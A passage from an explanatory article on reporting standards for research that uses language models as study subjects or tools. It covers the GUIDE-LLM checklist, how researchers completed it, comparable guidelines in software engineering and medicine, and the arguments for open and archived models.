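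The natural place to report non-answers is the item on post-processing, where researchers describe how they extracted a number or a choice from the model's text, what they did with unusable outputs and whether they excluded any. But they can meet this requirement by writing that a script removed invalid responses, without saying how many. The footbridge results showed that this number can matter a great deal.

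### Optional items and missing ones

Eight items failed in the second round. The proposal to share conversation transcripts received 53 votes, one fewer than it needed. Comparison with other models or methods received 39, and an explanation of how the researcher designed the prompt received 29, the fewest. The other five concerned the choice of model, test material in the training data, bias in the model, ethical implications and computing costs. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept all eight as optional items in the online version.

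None of the 29 draft items put to a vote covered trying alternative wordings, repeating the test on another date or giving people and the model matching instructions. The explanation of the optional comparison item mentions different prompts, but a researcher who tried only one can tick "no". Himmelreich's recommendations after his trolley study, which include using several wordings and testing on more than one date, therefore go well beyond the checklist.

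Feuerriegel and colleagues intended this, because they wanted researchers to disclose their choices and did not want to tell them which choices to make. Several experts also told them informally that they had voted against items they considered important because those items did not apply to enough kinds of study. This concern is reasonable for a checklist with such a wide scope. For example, if a researcher uses a model to label 10,000 social media posts and checks the labels against human ones, it may not matter whether the model would give the same labels two months later.

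It matters much more when the study makes a claim about the model itself. Pfeffer and colleagues reported enough about their trolley study to complete the most important items, yet they still drew a general conclusion from one wording per dilemma. They had also published their prompts, so Himmelreich could test that conclusion, which made its weakness easier to find.

Feuerriegel and colleagues also accept that reporting the settings does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce a result. They add that researchers could still get the result they want through careful prompting, and that preventing this may require more formal standards, including preregistration.

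### How researchers have filled it in

Marks and Vollberg's completed checklist is unusually informative about what they could not control. They requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. However, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2, accept only their default of 1, and the documentation for Moonshot's kimi-k2.5 also lists its temperature as fixed. OpenRouter does not report the temperature that a provider applied.

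A methods section that gave the temperature as 0.5 would therefore have been wrong for at least two models and probably for three. These temperature differences weaken comparisons between models, as Marks and Vollberg acknowledge. They matter less for the comparison between separate and joint ratings. The temperatures of the two models used there, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, were uncertain, but each model probably ran at the same temperature in both conditions.

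Marks and Vollberg also disclose in the checklist that OpenRouter offers no fixed snapshots and may send requests for the same model name to different hosts, or to copies with different numerical precision. One model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, disappeared from the service before the main data collection. They had to use its answers from February 2026, when their prompt did not yet state that the chance of winning was 50%. Any difference between this model and the others could come from the earlier wording, and they describe the result as preliminary.

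Marks and Vollberg's account of post-processing shows why raw answers are worth keeping. A program took the last number in each chat model's reply as the rating. But xAI's grok-4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. Marks and Vollberg found the error when they checked the stored replies, and corrected the data without querying the model again.

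Other checklists contain less information than their completed boxes suggest. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise supporting a simulated person in distress. They named the model behind the simulated person and the AI coach only as "gpt-4o", without the dated version and date of access that the instructions beside their answer call for. They also ticked "yes" for human validation, but their description cited earlier evidence that models can score empathy reliably and did not describe a check of the scores in their own study. A better answer would have been their follow-up experiment, in which people chose the more empathic of two conversations.

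*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a model help people understand charts about other AI systems. For a smaller validation study, its researchers generated the explanations on the ChatGPT website. They reported that they could not see the website's standing instructions or settings. They gave the version as the 27 March 2025 snapshot and the access period as March to June 2025. That period includes the short-lived GPT-4o update of April 2025, so one snapshot date may not describe all the sessions. They also answered "yes" to reporting exact prompts, but added that the printed opening sentence is more general than the one they used.

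These problems are visible only because the researchers completed the checklist, but a journal would miss them if it checked only that every box was filled in. An editor or reviewer has to check whether the answer identifies a version and whether a "yes" matches the description beside it. *How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends filling in the checklist during the study, which would help researchers record details, such as access dates, that are hard to reconstruct later.

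Content filters are easy to overlook because the core team merged the draft item on safety layers into the one on customisation. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of how models respond to simulated people seeking help, reports them well. It gives the four models' version identifiers, the months of access and the name of the hosting service, and states that the service's content filter was at its minimum setting. It also warns that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

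### Stricter rules in software engineering and medicine

Baltes and 21 colleagues go further than GUIDE-LLM in their guidelines for software engineering, last revised in June 2026. How a study uses the model determines what they require ("must") and what they recommend ("should"). They cover seven types of study, including those that use models in place of human participants, such as simulated surveys.

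| | GUIDE-LLM | Software engineering guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and settings | Core item | Included |
| Logs of the model's interactions | Optional | Included |
| Comparison with other models or methods | Optional | Suitable baselines, including an open model |
| Checking output against human judgement | Report whether and how it was done | Included as a step in the study |
| Limitations and what was done about them | No separate item | Included |

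The most important difference is that Baltes and colleagues also advise researchers on study design. A researcher can truthfully report that nobody checked the output and still complete GUIDE-LLM, whereas the software engineering guidelines recommend checking it. They also advise reviewers and specify whether each detail belongs in the paper or can go in the supplementary material.

More detailed rules also take researchers more time to follow. Baltes and colleagues describe guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human-computer interaction, which account for researchers' time and page limits. These guidelines let researchers choose which prompts to disclose based on how central each one is to their claims. In a comparison between a chatbot and people, the test prompt is always central, so researchers would still need to disclose it. The approach could save work in studies of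 large systems with dozens of minor prompts.

In medicine, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. TRIPOD-LLM covers matters that GUIDE-LLM does not, such as the patient population, the model's intended place in a patient's care and the involvement of patients in the design. It also emphasises how well the model performs the specific medical task.

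Feuerriegel and colleagues argue that many of these items do not suit behavioural research, where the prompt, the standing instructions, the sampling settings and the processing of answers can change a theoretical conclusion. But medicine has more experience of making such lists compulsory. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline, and researchers can also use these checklists when they design a study. That is the best time to notice that a planned comparison has only one wording or one model.

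### The case for open models

Even with a complete report, researchers cannot rerun a study on a model that its provider has retired, as Himmelreich found with o1-mini. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* that psychologists should prioritise open models as well as standardise their reporting.

Two of the four authors, Killian McLoughlin and M. J. Crockett, were also on GUIDE-LLM's core team. But the checklist does not require researchers to use an open model, or even to give a reason for choosing a closed one. The item on model choice, which covers openness and reproducibility, received 43 of the 80 votes and became optional. It also lists cost and ease of use as possible reasons for choosing a model.

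Cost is a serious objection for the largest models. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Marks and Vollberg, by contrast, spent about $70 on access to models through OpenRouter. Smaller open models need much less memory, but choosing one for that reason may change a study's results. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the size of the effects differed even between the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

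Running a model also takes skill. The researcher has to choose the software, the numerical precision and the format in which the model receives a conversation, and a mistake in any of these can change the answers. Some universities run open models for their staff, which reduces the cost and the technical work. But it also puts a serving layer back between the researcher and the model.

The third objection is that many research questions are about the products people use. Testing an archived copy of Llama will not show whether ChatGPT gives its users consistent moral advice. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* used popular models to represent what is commercially available.

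This objection does not apply when the model is only a tool. A psychologist who needs labels for interview transcripts is not studying GPT-4o, so an open model that labels them equally well is a better choice. It can also run locally, so the transcripts never leave the university. Simulated respondents are similar, since researchers use them to learn about people. If an open model and a closed one predict human answers equally well, the advantage of the open one is that others can check the result later.

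Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline, which is a sensible compromise for studies of commercial chatbots. Others can repeat the open-model part of the study, though this does not make the closed model's result repeatable. If the open model gives the same answers years later but the closed one does not, the change is less likely to come from differences in the rebuilt prompts or scoring.

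### What archived weights fix

Researchers who save a copy of a model's weights can keep using that model after the provider replaces or retires it. If they also save the software and its settings, they avoid unannounced changes to the serving layer. They can then run old and new prompts on the same model years apart. They can usually read the probability of each possible answer directly.

An open model offers less protection when it runs on someone else's server. Marks and Vollberg relied on a host for Llama 3.1 405B and lost access to it, even though its weights are available to download. A useful archive needs the exact weight files, the numerical precision, the software version and the code that turns a question into the model's input. Even then, rounding can cause small differences between machines.

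Archiving does not reduce prompt sensitivity. Llama 3 70B became 11.33 percentage points less accurate on one benchmark when Vaugrante and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Anyone with the same weights, prompts and software could probably reproduce that drop, but doing so would not show whether another phrase with the same meaning has the same effect, or whether the effect occurs in other models.

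Access to the weights also does not reveal the training data, and Baltes and colleagues point out that developers of "open" models often do not disclose it. A researcher who gives such a model a well-known psychology test may be unable to find out whether the model was trained on the test and its published results. If it was, the archived model may match the human answers every time because it has memorised them.
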